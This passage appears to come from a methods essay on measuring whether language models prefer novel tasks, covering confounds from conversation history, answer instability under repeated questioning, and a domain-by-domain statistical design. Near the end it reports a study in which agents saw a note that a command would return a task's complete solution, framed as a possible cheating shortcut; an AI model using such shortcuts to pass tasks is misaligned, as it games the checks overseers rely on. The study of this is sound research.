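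To separate the effect of a hint from that of familiarity, the researcher can vary the reason given for the history while keeping the tasks the same. The user could say in some conversations that a random draw picked the tasks and in others that a colleague left them behind. The reason should change how strong a hint the history gives, but not how familiar the tasks are. The researcher could also describe the creature task in the history without having the model carry it out. If the model avoids the task only after completing it, the cause may be an assumption that nobody needs the same work twice.

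### Does asking again read as a correction?

A model asked the same question twice in a conversation could change its answer because the repetition suggests that the first one was wrong. This would make a stable preference look like a passing one. The protocol avoids this by asking once per conversation, but a researcher who wants to watch a model's interest fade over a long conversation has to ask repeatedly.

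How the researcher asks seems to affect a model's answers more than repetition does. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash multiple-choice mathematics questions and then told it to "think again" nine times. Its accuracy fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1%. When they repeated the question instead, accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8%. Individual answers may have been less steady than this suggests, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in average accuracy.

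Tran tested challenging an answer separately from naming an alternative. Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated each of 81 factual errors once. Further requests to answer corrected two of them, and starting a fresh conversation corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75 to 95%. Challenges that named no alternative made answers less stable but didn't push them in any particular direction. In the standard request, Tran told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which probably explains some of the stability.

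A repeated choice should therefore use the same neutral words each time and never name either option outside the list. Even then, a falling choice rate does not prove that novelty is wearing off. Suppose each repetition makes the model switch 20% of the time, whichever task it picked before. A group of conversations that starts with 80% choosing the creature would go to

0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6^t

after t repetitions, which is 68%, 61% and then 56%. That looks just like fading interest, but the model is only switching at random. He and colleagues found that a similar two-state calculation closely tracked how accuracy changed over repeated questions. The remedy is to run the same sequence with a pair of tasks that stays new, by replacing both tasks with fresh ones of the same kind each time. If the rate falls just as fast, familiarity is not the cause. These results all come from factual questions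 and mostly from older models, so they are only a rough guide to choices between tasks.

### When novelty is what the model values

Some people always order the dish they have never tried. They have a lasting preference for novelty, even though their choice changes from one visit to the next. A model could have the same kind of preference. If n stayed at 1.00 across wordings, occasions and versions, calling it an error in the measurement of v would miss something important about the model.

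The protocol does not have to treat a taste for novelty as an error. A researcher can include it in n, include a taste for sea creatures in v, and report both.

One pair of tasks cannot show whether n is a general taste, because newness may make only creature tasks more appealing. The researcher needs new items in many domains, such as recipes, legal letters, place names, mathematics problems and tax forms. In each domain, the researcher matches two items of the same kind for rarity and vividness, and makes each one familiar in half of the conversations. This gives a separate value of n for each domain. Dull domains such as tax forms are especially useful, because a model that prefers the unfamiliar item is unlikely to be responding to its charm.

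The sample size is now the number of domains rather than the number of wordings. With 20 domains, an average n of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 between domains, the standard error is 0.8/√20, or 0.18. The average is 2.8 standard errors above zero, which is reasonably strong evidence of a general taste. A simpler check is to count the domains where n is positive. If newness made no difference, 15 or more of the 20 would be positive only about 2% of the time.

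| Result across domains | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| n is positive in nearly all, including the dull ones | A general taste for novelty |
| n is positive in a few related domains | Newness matters only for certain kinds of content |
| n varies around zero | No general taste for novelty |
| n is positive only when a prompt calls the item "new" | A response to the label |

A model with a general taste for novelty should also turn to the next unfamiliar recipe once it has seen the current one several times, and it should give up some points to get it. A model that varies its picks at random would show neither pattern. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that today's agents explore by chance rather than out of curiosity. It would reserve "curiosity" for systems that keep a predictive model of what they are investigating, improve it as they learn, and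 use it to decide what to do next. A taste for novelty need not meet that standard, but it must depend on what the model has already encountered.

There is some reason to doubt that current models are drawn to the unexpected. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested agents in environments where they could come across a ready-made solution to their task. On one set of tasks, the agents found the solution in 79 to 81% of runs but used it in only 37 to 50%. On another, in over 90% of attempts they saw a note stating that a command would return the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. An agent drawn to the unexpected should have tried it more often. But training may have taught the agents that using such a command is cheating, so ignoring it could reflect restraint as much as a lack of interest. A fairer test would use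 harmless surprises with no bearing on the task, such as an unexplained file of poems in a folder of invoices.
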